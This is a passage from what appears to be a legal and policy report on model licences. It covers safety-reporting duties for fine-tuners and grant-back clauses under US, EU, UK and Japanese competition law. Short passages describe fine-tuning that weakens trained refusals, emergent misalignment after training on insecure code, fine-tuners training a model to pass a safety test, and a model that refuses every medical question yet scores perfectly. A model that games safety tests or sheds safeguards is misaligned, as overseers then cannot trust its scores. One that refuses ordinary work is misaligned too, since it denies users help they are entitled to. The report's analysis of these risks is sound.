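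Running 500 requests through a model the firm already operates costs little. Repeated runs, paid judges and human checking cost more, and Domingues and colleagues cite expense as a reason for training each combination only once. It would be sensible for the licensor to supply the test, the judge and the original model's score, and for the fine-tuner to pay for the computing time. The licensor learns from everyone's results, while each fine-tuner gains little from its own report. But a fine-tuner that has seen the questions can train its model to pass them, and a list of well-made dangerous requests should be kept from strangers. The licensor could send a fresh selection each time, though this would make scores harder to compare.

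### Removed safeguards and declared purposes

A duty to report the removal of a named safeguard suits filters, which someone either runs or doesn't. NVIDIA's guardrail term depends on this kind of fact. A fine-tuner needs no test to know that it has removed a filter, and can hardly claim not to have noticed. The duty works badly for trained refusals, since fine-tuning a model on medical dialogues, for example, can weaken them without the firm removing anything. It would also produce needless reports from firms that had replaced a filter with a better one, or whose model ran where there was nothing to filter. The drafter would have to say whether a fine-tuner that downloads the weights and never installs the filter has "removed" it.

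Purpose has the advantage that the fine-tuner knows it before training starts. It can be hard to prove, but the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under draft guidance that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending them. Endal and colleagues note that someone who repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk can become its provider. A model licence could likewise rely on the fine-tuner's documents and ask for a report when they mention, say, virology or offensive hacking.

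That would give the licensor early notice of some sensitive projects. It would miss the medical firm, whose purpose is respectable, and anyone willing to describe a dangerous project in harmless terms. It would also cover many careful laboratories whose models were no more dangerous than the original.

These triggers would work better together. A licence could require the fine-tuner to run the test before deploying changed weights, since it is easy to establish whether weights have changed. The fine-tuner would then report only if the score fell by more than the margin. Switching off a named filter could require a separate notice. The model's purpose could determine which test applies, so that a biology company's model is tested on more questions about pathogens than a shopping assistant is.

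### Hard cases

The table takes each trigger on its own and shows whether it would require a report.

| Change | Every derivative | Computing power | Drop on a test | Safeguard removed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm's tool that discusses attacks | Yes | No | Probably | Only if a filter goes | Yes |
| Model adapted to a new language | Yes | Rarely | Not on an English test | No | No |
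| Merge of two harmless models | Yes | No | Only if the merged model does worse | No | No |
| Unpublished research model | Yes | No | If the score falls | If a filter goes | Depends on the project |
| Stronger safeguards | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |

A security firm needs a model that can explain attacks so that its clients can defend against them. The model's score on a general test will fall because it answers questions the original refused, but a report of that fall would only repeat what the licensor knew when it granted the licence. Domingues and colleagues faced a similar problem and left out questions that matched the training task, such as requests for malware when they tested a model trained on insecure code. A licence could list agreed topics and apply the margin to everything else, if enough questions remained. The researchers dropped any category with fewer than 100 questions.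 The licensor might still want a single report about the exempted topic, because anyone who stole the model could get the same explanations of attacks.

How the firm builds its training data also matters. In the original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That context has to be in the examples themselves, because a respectable purpose stated only in the licence application won't affect the training.

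A test that only checks whether safety scores have dropped can miss the risk created by improving a model's language skills. Suppose the original model refuses 96% of dangerous requests in English but only 70% in another language, which it writes badly. A firm trains it to write that language fluently. Both refusal rates stay the same, but far more people can now make good use of the model in the language where its safeguards are weaker. Catching this would require a minimum score in each language the fine-tuner offers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only in English and warn that fine-tuning may affect safety differently in other languages.

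Merging combines the weights of two models, for instance by averaging them, and needs almost no computing power. Both models may have passed their tests, but those results don't show how the merged model will behave. The specimen clause compares the derivative with "the original model", which is unclear when there are two originals, perhaps from different licensors with different tests. The fine-tuner could run each licensor's test on the merged model and compare the result with that licensor's original.

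For research models that stay in the laboratory, one report per project would be enough, with a further duty if the team shares the weights or loses control of them. The European Commission generally applies a provider's duties once a model reaches the market. It counts internal use only where that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. The specimen clause has no such limit, so it would burden a team that studies why safeguards fail and often produces weakened models.

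A change that strengthens a safeguard is also safety-relevant, and a licensor would want to know about it. One candidate is the method in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which suppressed a particular pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning and cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The specimen clause would not require a firm that invented such a method to report it. Extending the clause to cover improvements would bring back the problem with grant-backs, so offering a lower licence fee in return for sharing the method seems better. The licensor would also need to check that the model was still useful, because a model that refused every medical question would get a perfect score on a test of dangerous requests.

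## Grant-back clauses in United States antitrust law

American courts judge each grant-back clause by its effect on competition in the relevant market, rather than banning or approving all such clauses. The Supreme Court made this approach possible in 1947, in a case about a candy-packaging machine, although the Justice Department was much stricter about grant-backs for most of the 1970s.

### The packaging-machine case

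The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Transparent-Wrap Machine Corp. v. Stokes & Smith Co.* (1947). Transparent-Wrap owned the patents on the Transwrap, a machine that made, filled and sealed transparent packages. In 1937 it sold its business in the United States, Canada and Mexico to Stokes & Smith, along with an exclusive licence to make and sell the machine there. The licence ran for ten years, and Stokes & Smith could renew it for five years at a time while the patents lasted.

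If Stokes invented a better way for the machine to make or close packages, it had to both report the improvement ("submit the same to the Licensor") and let Transparent-Wrap patent it in its own name. Stokes could use the improvement in its territory without paying more. If Transparent-Wrap chose not to apply for a patent, Stokes could, and Transparent-Wrap could still use the invention elsewhere.

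Some years later Transparent-Wrap found that Stokes had taken out several improvement patents. It demanded them, and when Stokes didn't comply, it gave notice that it would end the licence. Stokes asked a court to declare the clause unlawful, lost at trial and won on appeal.

The appeals court relied on tying cases, in which courts had refused to help patent owners who made licensees buy unpatented supplies from them, such as salt tablets for a patented dispensing machine. Those courts had reasoned that a patent gives its owner control over only the invention. Making a licensee surrender its own inventions seemed to the judges to be the same kind of overreach. They were also concerned that the improvement patents would outlast the original ones, so if Stokes ever let the licence lapse, it would need Transparent-Wrap's permission to use what it had invented. Stokes would have to stop patenting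 improvements or keep renewing the licence "to escape the consequences of its own ingenuity".

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, distinguished requiring licensees to hand over improvement patents from requiring them to buy the patent owner's salt. The salt requirement gives the owner a protection from competition in salt that no law grants, whereas an improvement patent is a lawful monopoly whoever owns it. Congress had also let inventors assign their patents without limiting what they could accept in return, so the majority saw no reason to allow payment in cash but not in the form of a licence.

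Stokes's supporters argued that a licensee that must hand over its inventions will invent less. The majority was not persuaded on the facts, because Stokes could use every improvement at once and paid no additional royalty. It thought it too speculative to judge whether Stokes would have done better without the clause. This part of the opinion is rather thin, because a licensee that may use its invention only while a licence lasts has less to gain from inventing than an owner does.

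The Supreme Court held only that a duty to assign improvement patents is not "per se illegal and unenforceable", so a court can't strike it down without looking further. Douglas warned that a patent owner could use such clauses to collect the inventions of an entire industry and keep control long after the basic patent expired. The appeals court had not considered whether this clause broke the antitrust laws, so the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding that question.

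The majority imagined the owner of an unpatented machine who leases it on condition that the lessee assign any improvement patents, and thought this would be lawful. A developer that licenses model weights without holding a patent on them is in much the same position. But the majority's example concerned improvements that the lessee had patented. A fine-tuner's weights are usually unpatented, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers them, so the argument that the licensor is merely acquiring a monopoly Congress has already authorised is weaker.

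### Glass containers and light bulbs

Transparent-Wrap involved one licensee. Douglas cited the Supreme Court's decision two years earlier in Hartford-Empire v. United States (1945) as a dramatic illustration of the danger when powerful companies gather improvements from a whole industry.

Hartford-Empire held patents on machines that feed molten glass into moulds and shape it into containers. By 1938 it had more than 600 patents and had pooled them with those of other leading glass companies through cross-licences. Of the glass containers made on such machines in the United States, 94% were made on machines licensed under the pool. The companies used their licences to decide who could make which types of glassware, and in some cases how much. Grant-backs were only part of the scheme, but they helped to keep the pool complete, because a licensee that invented a better machine would strengthen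 the pool instead of escaping it. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that the companies had broken the antitrust laws but softened the lower court's remedies.

In 1949 a federal court in New Jersey similarly held that General Electric had unlawfully monopolised the light bulb industry. The company's licences to Westinghouse and several smaller manufacturers limited how many bulbs they could sell and gave General Electric rights in the patents they obtained. By the time its basic patents expired, General Electric had access to a stream of newer ones. In 1953 the court ordered the company to dedicate its existing lamp patents to the public.

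The grant-backs in these cases harmed competition in combination with quotas and agreements to divide the market, so neither case proves that a grant-back alone would have been unlawful. The cases do show why the number of licensees matters. A grant-back in one negotiated AI licence would resemble the Transwrap arrangement. If the developer of a leading model put the same clause in a standard licence, it could collect improvements from thousands of fine-tuners, and a court would have more reason to compare the clause to the grant-backs in the light bulb case.

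### The rule of reason

Antitrust courts judge agreements in two main ways, which Murray's *Antitrust and Patent License Agreements* traces to Supreme Court decisions of 1940 and 1911. Under the per se rule, certain agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are unlawful regardless of any business justification. Under the rule of reason, the court examines the market, weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, and strikes it down only if the restraint is unreasonable. The Transparent-Wrap decision held that grant-backs are not per se unlawful.

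A rule-of-reason case now usually has three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in Ohio v. American Express (2018). The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market. The defendant can then show that the agreement also benefits competition. If the defendant succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same benefit.

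The last step could be difficult for a licensor that demands too much. Suppose it requires fine-tuners to return their weights and license them back, on the grounds that it needs to know when safeguards have weakened. A fine-tuner could answer that test results, reported under something like the specimen clause, would give the licensor that information. If the licensor replied that it couldn't verify the results, an audit or a copy of the weights for testing only would solve that problem without giving the licensor a product to sell.

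In 1978 a federal appeals court applied the rule of reason to a grant-back in Santa Fe-Pomeroy v. P & Z, a dispute over a patented method of building underground walls, and upheld the clause. Courts in this and other cases have asked:

- whether the grant-back is exclusive, and if so whether the licensee may still use its own improvement
- whether the licensor may, or must, pass the improvement on to others
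- whether the clause covers only improvements to the licensed invention, or unrelated inventions too
- how long it lasts and whether the licensor pays for what it receives
- whether the parties have market power or compete with each other
- whether the clause discourages research.

No single answer decides the case. A duty to deliver weights could do well on most of these questions if the licensor received only a non-exclusive right to test them and the duty covered only models built from the licensed weights. Someone drafting an AI licence could easily make the scope too broad. A grant-back that defined derivatives as broadly as Ai2's low-risk ImpACT licence did would cover models containing none of the licensor's weights.

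Murray objects that the rule of reason is vague and expensive to litigate. He proposes that courts treat each patent licence as a joint venture, with less suspicion of ventures in research and development than of those in production or marketing, which are closer to customers. Fine-tuning does not fit neatly into either group, because the output of the research is often the product itself. But the complaint about expense is serious, because a small fine-tuner could have a good case against a grant-back and still be unable to afford the economists needed to prove it.

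### The Nine No-Nos

The Justice Department was stricter than the courts. In the 1970s its enforcement policy relied on a list of nine patent-licensing practices that became known as the Nine No-Nos. Bruce Wilson, an official in its Antitrust Division, had said that these would lead to antitrust trouble "in virtually all cases". One was requiring a licensee to assign its future patents to the licensor. The Supreme Court had declined to condemn much the same practice in 1947. Others included tying and compulsory package licences, which require a customer to take a whole bundle of patents. The list did not bind the courts, but a company would need a strong reason to include a term that the Department had promised to challenge.

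Tom (2019), in *The IP Guidelines*, calls this approach "nominalism" because the name of a practice determined its treatment. Once an official had labelled a term a mandatory grant-back, nobody had to ask whether it had hurt anyone. Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago began asking why patent owners wanted such terms, and often found an innocent explanation. For grant-backs, the explanation was that patent owners feared a licensee's improvement would shut them out. Tom thinks the Department's hostility "undoubtedly" prevented some licences, which is plausible, though he does not estimate how many.

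On 5 November 1981 Abbott Lipsky, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, criticised the list in a speech to the American Bar Association. *U.S. Antitrust Official Enunciates Softer Government Line on Patent and Know-How Restrictions*, which printed most of the speech, linked his criticism to the Reagan administration's more permissive attitude. McGrath (1984), in *Patent Licensing*, a speech given as head of the Division, added that growing foreign competition made it more important not to restrict American companies unreasonably. The economic arguments had been available for years before the policy changed, so Reagan's election probably mattered as much as they did.

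The list was easy to understand, which might have been useful to AI developers. At hearings the agencies held in 2002, some participants still wanted "red flags" and "green lights" for licence terms. One suggested looking for grant-backs that outlasted the licence or covered products only marginally related to it, but conceded that such shortcuts would be hard to define.

### The 1995 and 2017 guidelines

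The Justice Department and the FTC put the new approach into joint licensing guidelines in 1995 and updated them in January 2017. In Section 5.6, the agencies write that grant-backs can reward the licensor for making further innovation possible and let the two sides share risk. Their concern is that licensees will do substantially less research and development, which would reduce rivalry.

The agencies then apply the rule of reason, looking at the whole licence and at market conditions. An important factor is whether the licensor has market power over the technology or over research and development. If the clause seems likely to significantly reduce licensees' incentive to invest in improvements, the agencies consider whether it also spreads improvements more widely, encourages owners to license, or otherwise increases competition and output. They also consider whether grant-backs in that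 market generally encourage the original innovation. They regard non-exclusive grant-backs as less likely to do harm, because the licensee can still license its improvement to others.

The 2017 update changed little of this. In a marked-up draft from August 2016, the Department of Justice and FTC replaced "innovation market" with "research and development market" and "have anticompetitive effects" with "harm competition". They also added a note about patent pools that had narrowed their grant-backs and received a favourable review. Jones Day's *US Agencies Issue New Antitrust Guidelines for Intellectual Property Licensing* (2017) found only minor differences between the draft and the final text. The Department of Justice's *2017 Update of the Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2017) states that the agencies did not intend to change their enforcement approach.

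The guidelines also contain a safety zone for licences that the agencies will ordinarily not challenge. The terms must not be anticompetitive on their face, and the parties must together have no more than 20% of each market the licence significantly affects. The National Law Review explains that where the competition is in research and market shares are no guide, there must be at least four other independent organisations with the means and incentive to do closely substitutable work. Many licences for smaller open-weight models would probably qualify. An exclusive grant-back might not. If it bars even the fine-tuner from using its own model, the agencies can treat it as an acquisition and analyse it like a merger, and the safety zone does not apply.

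The 2017 guidelines are still in effect. They and the agencies' 2007 report on intellectual property remain on the Department of Justice's *Guidelines and Policy Statements* page, which has an entry from as late as November 2025. A memo by the law firm Cadwalader calls the guidelines "still current" and notes that the first Trump administration decided not to reopen them.

In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their related guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they began asking what should replace those guidelines, and DLA Piper (2026) lists joint licensing among the possible topics. New guidance could therefore affect licences between rival AI companies even if section 5.6 stays the same. None of these documents binds a court or prevents a fine-tuner from bringing its own antitrust suit.

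### Four factors, two clauses

In their 2007 report, *Antitrust Enforcement and Intellectual Property Rights*, the Department of Justice and FTC said they expected most grant-backs either to raise no concerns or to have benefits that outweighed them. They named four factors as particularly relevant: the patent holder's market power, unlawful coordination among competitors, barriers to entry and the incentive to innovate. The specimen clause can usefully be compared with a return duty under which the fine-tuner delivers its weights and grants the licensor a non-exclusive licence to sell the model.

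The licensor's **market power** is the same whichever clause it chooses. The agencies do not presume that a patent or copyright confers market power, because customers may have good substitutes, as fine-tuners of open-weight models often do. A fine-tuner has less choice if one model is far ahead at the task it needs, or if it has already built a product on the licensor's model and the licensor adds the new terms at renewal. Even a dominant licensor could probably defend a duty to report test scores, since the fine-tuner gives up little. Market power could decide a case about the return duty, because fine-tuners would have to hand over valuable work to keep access to a model they couldn't replace.

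The specimen clause looks worst on **coordination**, because the report includes release plans and the licensor may be a rival. If several competing fine-tuners report to the same licensor, the licensor could also pass hints from one to another. A one-way report could make an agreement to stop competing easier to reach, though it is not itself such an agreement.

The test scores are much less of a problem. In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which also remains on the Justice Department's list, the agencies distinguished technical information about threats from competitively sensitive information such as prices and business plans. A refusal rate looks more like technical information. The licensor could leave out the release plans, or send them to safety staff who may not share them with the sales team. It shouldn't count on the "safety" label to excuse careless drafting. In September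 2026, the FTC's chair doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Weights returned before launch can be just as revealing, because the licensor can measure exactly what its rival's product does and knows that it may sell the same product itself. Returning them after release would reveal less.

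**Entry** is hardly an issue under the specimen clause, because the fine-tuner can still release its model and license it to anyone. The same is true under the return duty, since the licence is non-exclusive, but the licensor collects everyone's improvements while each fine-tuner has only its own. The 2007 report cites scholars who worry about this accumulation in patents, where the original owner can use other people's improvements to extend its control. The effect may be weaker for models, because merging two fine-tuned models can make both worse, whereas a company can use two patented improvements in one machine. If the duty also covered training data, the licensor could train a new model on all of it, and a newcomer would find that model much harder to match.

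The clauses differ most clearly in their effect on **the incentive to innovate**. The specimen clause takes nothing that a fine-tuner can sell. It might discourage some firms from running a safeguard test they could otherwise avoid, but that would harm safety without harming competition much. The return duty, by contrast, would let the licensor sell the fine-tuner's own model to the same customers.

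The agencies are less concerned about non-exclusive grant-backs than exclusive ones, which may be a mistake for fine-tuned models. A licensor that receives rights to an improvement in a patented machine still has to build the machine and learn how to make it work, so the licensee keeps a head start. Fine-tuned weights are close to a finished product, and copying them costs almost nothing, so giving the licensor a non-exclusive licence to sell them could eliminate most of the fine-tuner's advantage on the day they are delivered.

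The agencies compare this loss with what would have happened without the clause. If the licensor would otherwise have kept its model to itself, fine-tuners might have had nothing to improve. This argument is strong when a developer is negotiating its first licence that lets others hold the weights, but weak when it has already published a similar model without a grant-back. The terms of Llama 4 and Gemma 4 suggest that at least some large developers will license their models without one.

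### Where the patent cases stop helping

All these cases concern rights in improvements, mostly patented ones, and a report alone transfers no rights. The Transwrap clause required Stokes to submit its inventions, and Transparent-Wrap complained that Stokes had neither disclosed nor assigned them. But the judges argued only about the assignment and had no reason to decide whether a duty to disclose would have been lawful by itself.

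It is tempting to reason that if a licensor may sometimes demand the whole improvement, it may always demand a description of it. That doesn't follow, because the two demands can harm competition in different ways. A grant-back weakens the licensee's reward for inventing. A report can give a rival confidential information while leaving the reward intact. The more relevant precedents for the specimen clause are therefore cases about competitors exchanging information. In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), the Supreme Court said that such exchanges are not automatically unlawful, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. Those questions lead back to the release plans. (A separate doctrine, copyright misuse, could make an overreaching licence unenforceable even without an antitrust violation.)

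The patent cases are also little help with the main reason for a safety clause, protecting people outside the contract. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition, because the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effects on competition. A licensor therefore couldn't justify taking a rival's model just by showing that this might prevent an attack. It would have a stronger argument if it showed that hearing about faults leads it to license its model more widely, or to customers it would otherwise turn away, which the agencies count as a benefit.

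## Grant-back clauses in EU, UK and Japanese competition law

American courts weigh each grant-back under the rule of reason, whereas the European Union and the United Kingdom first distinguish exclusive grant-backs from non-exclusive ones. A non-exclusive grant-back is automatically lawful if the rules cover that kind of licence and the parties' market shares are low enough. An exclusive grant-back is never automatically lawful, though it may still be found lawful. Japan's competition authority ruled in 2008 against a Microsoft licence term that gave the company free use of its licensees' patents.

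### How a block exemption works

Under Article 101 of the EU treaty, a competition authority or claimant must first show that an agreement restricts competition. The parties can then save the agreement by proving that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions needed to achieve that benefit, and leaves enough competition in the market.

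Proving all this for every licence would be expensive, and the parties would not know the answer until someone challenged them. A block exemption settles the matter in advance for a category of agreements. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Application of the Chapter I Prohibition in the Competition Act 1998* (2026) explains that agreements in the category would probably pass if assessed individually, so any agreement that meets the conditions is exempt.

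*Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) is the EU's block exemption for technology licences. It took effect on 1 May 2026, replacing a 2014 regulation, and runs until 30 April 2038. Licences that complied with the old rules have until 30 April 2027 to adapt. A licence that doesn't qualify for the exemption needs an individual assessment, but it is not presumed unlawful.

The main condition is market share. Parties that compete may have a combined share of no more than 20% of any relevant market, and parties that don't compete may have no more than 30% each. The limits apply to the markets for both the technology and the products made with it. The regulation measures a technology's share by the sales of all products that use it, whether the licensor or a licensee sells them.

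Suppose clinics spend €200 million a year on AI assistants. Products built on the licensor's model account for €50 million of this, including €10 million for the firm that fine-tunes the model for clinics, so the licensor's technology has a 25% share. If the licensor doesn't sell an assistant and has no real prospect of doing so, the parties are not competitors and the licence is within the 30% limit. If €20 million of the €50 million comes from the licensor's own assistant, the parties are competitors. Their combined product sales are only 15% of the market, but the technology's 25% share exceeds the 20% limit, so the licence needs an individual assessment.

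A technology with no product sales in the previous year is treated as having a market share of zero, and a licence that later exceeds a market-share limit keeps its exemption for three more calendar years. Both rules help AI developers, whose models may be obsolete before the three years end. The regulation doesn't settle whether each new version of a model counts as a new technology.

### Exclusive and non-exclusive grant-backs

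Some terms, such as price-fixing, remove the exemption from the whole agreement. The terms listed in Article 5 lose the exemption themselves, but the rest of the licence stays exempt if it can stand without them. Article 5(1)(a) lists exclusive grant-backs, which include any duty on the licensee to "grant an exclusive licence or to assign rights ..." over its own improvements or new applications.

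Article 5(1)(a)'s coverage of new applications matters for fine-tuning, because a general model adapted to read X-rays may be no better at anything else. The article also covers obligations to assign patents. The packaging-machine company in the Transparent-Wrap case could still use its improvements but had to assign the patents on them, so its clause would apparently fall under the article today.

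The European Commission draws this distinction because it expects exclusive grant-backs to weaken the licensee's incentive to innovate. Under paragraphs 156 to 159 of its guidelines, paying for the improvement doesn't bring an exclusive clause back within the exemption, but it helps in an individual assessment, since a licensee that expects payment has more reason to innovate. The amount and whether it reflects the improvement's value both matter, so a small fixed fee for every derivative model would count for less than a share of the revenue.

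An exclusive grant-back is also more harmful if the licensor's technology is far ahead. Its licensees may then be among the few likely sources of a future rival, and the clause takes away the rights to improvements that they would need to become one. The harm is greater still if the few companies that control the available technologies all impose such clauses.

Non-exclusive grant-backs are exempt within the market-share limits, even if only the licensee must share its improvements and the licensor passes them on to other licensees. The European Commission reasons that this can spread new technology, especially when every licensee knows from the start that it will receive the others' improvements on equal terms. A licensor that kept every improvement for its own products would also qualify, although the argument about spreading technology would then be much weaker.

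Above the limits, non-exclusive grant-backs can still harm competition. The Commission gives the example of two competitors that license each other's technology and must share all improvements, so that neither can get ahead. It also considers harm more likely when the licensor has more market power and its grant-back clauses cover more of the market. The licensor of a leading AI model could have such power, and a grant-back clause in its standard licence could cover much of the market.

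The distinction between exclusive and non-exclusive grant-backs makes the law predictable, but it fits fine-tuned models rather badly. A non-exclusive right to sell finished weights can remove most of a fine-tuner's advantage on the day the fine-tuner delivers them (see the previous section). The exemption would still cover that right, but not an exclusive licence over a trivial improvement. The Commission can withdraw the exemption from a harmful agreement, but only for the future, and it has to prove the harm.

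### Whether a model licence qualifies

The regulation covers licences of "technology rights" between two businesses for producing goods or services. The listed rights include patents, software copyrights and know-how, but not model weights as such.

Weights delivered under a confidential contract might qualify as know-how, which means practical information that is secret, substantial and identified. Published weights can't, because they aren't secret. If a developer negotiates a licence and later publishes the same weights, an exemption based only on know-how ends at that point. (If the licensee leaks them, the exemption continues for the rest of the agreement.)

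Even secret weights may not be "substantial", as know-how must be. The European Commission says know-how is not substantial if the licensee could make the product with freely available technology. A firm building a simple medical chatbot could perhaps use a free open-weight model instead of the confidential weights. If so, those weights might not count as know-how, even if they produced a somewhat better chatbot. The firm would have a stronger case that they do count if no free model could do the job.

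That leaves software copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all. The code supplied with a model may be protected, but it is often a minor part of what the fine-tuner wants. If a court decided that some other kind of copyright protected weights, the Commission would generally apply the same principles.

The requirement of production is easier to meet. A company meets it if it "adds significant value to the software through modification or further development" rather than merely reselling it, and most commercial fine-tuning should qualify. The Commission excludes software distributed under clickwrap licences, which users accept by clicking a button, and many fine-tuners accept a model's licence this way. The Commission seems to have ordinary users of finished software in mind, so the exclusion probably doesn't extend to a firm that builds a product with the model,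 but the guidelines don't address that case.

A licence also needs a reasonably clear link to a product. The medical firm's licence has that link, even if the firm must do some research before its assistant is ready. The link is weaker in a licence that lets a laboratory study a model, or lets anyone fine-tune it for any purpose. Research licences may come under a separate exemption for research and development. Hosted fine-tuning looks more like buying a service, which is closer to what the EU's rules on supply agreements cover.

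Article 101 applies only to "undertakings", meaning anyone engaged in economic activity, whatever their legal form. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for personal use isn't one, so a grant-back clause in their licence falls outside Article 101. That could change if the hobbyist starts selling access to the model.

The exemption is therefore most useful for a negotiated licence to hold secret weights, and least certain for a public download. A licence that doesn't qualify can still be lawful. The European Commission considers a breach of Article 101 unlikely if at least four independent technologies compete with the licensed one and the agreement contains no hardcore restriction, such as price-fixing. Read literally, this covers even an exclusive grant-back, which isn't a hardcore restriction. The alternatives must be commercially realistic, so weaker models that no clinic would buy wouldn't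 count.

### The specimen clause and two return duties

If the medical firm's licence qualifies and both parties are within the market-share limits, reporting the two refusal rates should cause little difficulty. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply to the specimen clause because the clause requires test results and release plans but transfers no rights.

Sharing the release plans is riskier if the licensor also sells to clinics. The European Commission assesses exchanges of sensitive information that go beyond what the licence needs under its separate guidelines on agreements between competitors. In its guidance on licensing databases, it treats an exchange as a restriction by object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing and details of changes in the companies' market conduct. Nobody then has to prove the exchange's effects. Giving a rival a launch date comes close to this. The licensor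 would also have difficulty showing that the exchange is necessary, since the current Llama and Gemma licences work without it. Asking only whether anyone is already using the model would avoid most of the problem, but it would give the licensor less chance to issue a warning before launch.

Suppose the firm must deliver its altered weights and give the licensor a non-exclusive licence to sell them. The block exemption covers this duty, even though it is one-sided and the firm would probably dislike it far more than the specimen clause. The duty loses that protection if the licensor has its own assistant and the technology's share is 25%, as in the second version of the example. An authority would then look at the licensor's market power, how many other fine-tuners are bound by the same term, and whether clinics and fine-tuners have good alternatives.

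If the firm had to assign the model to the licensor, that duty would be outside the exemption even if both parties' market shares were tiny. The rest of the licence would stay exempt if it could operate without the duty. If an authority found that the duty restricted competition, the licensor would have to explain why a less restrictive term would not be enough, much as it would under the American rule of reason.

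The licensor could argue that it needs to own the derivative model for safety reasons, and EU law is somewhat more open to this argument than American law. The European Commission accepts that, in exceptional cases, even a hardcore restriction can fall outside the prohibition if it is objectively necessary for safety or health because the product is dangerous. The same reasoning should be available for milder restrictions. But the need must arise from objective factors, so the licensor couldn't rely on its own cautious policy alone. It would have to show that safety required ownership and that a copy for testing would not be enough.

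A broader grant-back could put the whole licence at risk. Between competitors, limiting the licensee's use of its own separate technology is a hardcore restriction. Requiring the licensee to assign every model it makes, including those built without the licensor's weights, might well count as one.

### The UK's 2026 order

*The Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* (2026) also took effect on 1 May 2026 and lasts until the end of 2038. Its wording on exclusive grant-backs is almost the same as the EU regulation's. These clauses are not exempt, but the rest of the agreement still is if the clause is severable.

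The EU and UK measure market position differently. Ashurst's *EU & UK technology licensing rules* (2026) reports that the UK wanted to address the difficulty of calculating shares in technology markets. The UK order therefore lets the parties pass the technology-market part of the test by showing that at least three independent technologies compete with the licensed one. They must still meet the 20% or 30% share limit in the product market.

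In the example where the licensor sells its own assistant, the parties together have 15% of product sales, but the technology has 25%, so the licence would exceed the EU limit. It would pass the UK test if three other developers offered models that could realistically replace the licensor's. Any licensor with several close open-weight rivals could benefit from the UK test if its licence covered a qualifying right.

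The UK list of qualifying rights is also slightly longer because it includes copyright in databases and the separate database right. This could help a licensor that supplies a training dataset with its model, though it wouldn't make the model's weights count as a database.

EU and UK law can differ on whether the parties to a licence are competitors. Under the EU rules, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Technology Transfer Agreements* (2026), a company is a potential competitor if it has "real and concrete possibilities" of entering the market soon enough to put pressure on the companies already there. Under the UK rules, the test is whether it would probably enter in response to a small, permanent price rise. A licensor that was already preparing a medical product for reasons other than a price rise could therefore be a competitor under the EU rules but not under the UK rules.

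### Japan's decision against Microsoft

Microsoft licensed Windows to computer manufacturers on condition that they would not sue it or its other licensees for infringing their patents through Windows. The manufacturers kept their patents and could license them for other uses, but Microsoft could build the inventions into Windows for nothing. In effect this was a broad, free, non-exclusive grant-back. (The EU also treats a promise not to sue as a kind of licence.)

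The promise covered future versions of Windows and continued for a time after the contract ended. It became a greater burden on the manufacturers as Microsoft added audio and video functions to Windows, an area where several of them held valuable patents. *The effects of non-assertion of patents provisions* (Matsushima, Arai and colleagues, 2011) quotes the decision's account of complaints from Panasonic, Sony and Toshiba, which asked Microsoft to remove the term. Sharp, which had few relevant patents, and Sotec, which sold computers without customising Windows, did not ask for its removal.

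In July 2004 the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) recommended that Microsoft drop the term. Microsoft (2004) replied that the term had been in its contracts for over a decade and that it encouraged manufacturers to raise patent concerns before a new version shipped. Microsoft contested the JFTC's finding but removed the term from contracts signed from August 2004. The promises in older contracts remained in force.

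Microsoft argued at the hearing that such terms were common in the industry and prevented expensive lawsuits. It also said that manufacturers had paid lower royalties in return for their promises, so cancelling those promises would let them keep the discount without giving Microsoft what it had bargained for. This last point has some merit, and a similar argument would apply to a fine-tuner that accepted a return duty in exchange for a cheaper licence.

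The JFTC nevertheless ruled against Microsoft on 16 September 2008. Mondaq's *JFTC issued Microsoft ruling on its NAP clause practice*, a summary by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, sets out the JFTC's reasoning. Manufacturers couldn't predict which of their inventions would end up in Windows, and Microsoft gave them too little information to check. Once an invention was included, competitors could use it free for an almost unlimited period. The JFTC concluded that this had weakened the manufacturers' incentive to develop audio and video technology, and that the surviving promises continued to do so. It accepted that the term helped keep a widely used platform stable but found that the harm was greater. The offence was an unfair trade practice called dealing on restrictive terms. It doesn't always require market power, but the JFTC also gave weight to Microsoft's.

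In 2004, the JFTC recommended that Microsoft nullify the provisions retroactively and tell the manufacturers that it would not enforce them. The JFTC later issued a cease-and-desist order. The European Commission had apparently been more lenient, since Microsoft claimed that the provisions had "passed muster" there in 2001.

Matsushima and colleagues, one of whom worked at the JFTC's research centre, built an economic model of the dispute. A monopoly supplier sells to two manufacturers, each of which spends money on reducing its costs. With the clause, the supplier builds their improvements into its own product, so each manufacturer also receives a fraction γ of its rival's improvement. For a given volume of sales, the equations make each manufacturer's effort proportional to 7 − 5γ, because helping a rival makes an improvement less profitable. But each unit of effort now saves the two manufacturers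 1 + γ units of cost between them. The overall saving therefore depends on:

(1 + γ)(7 − 5γ)

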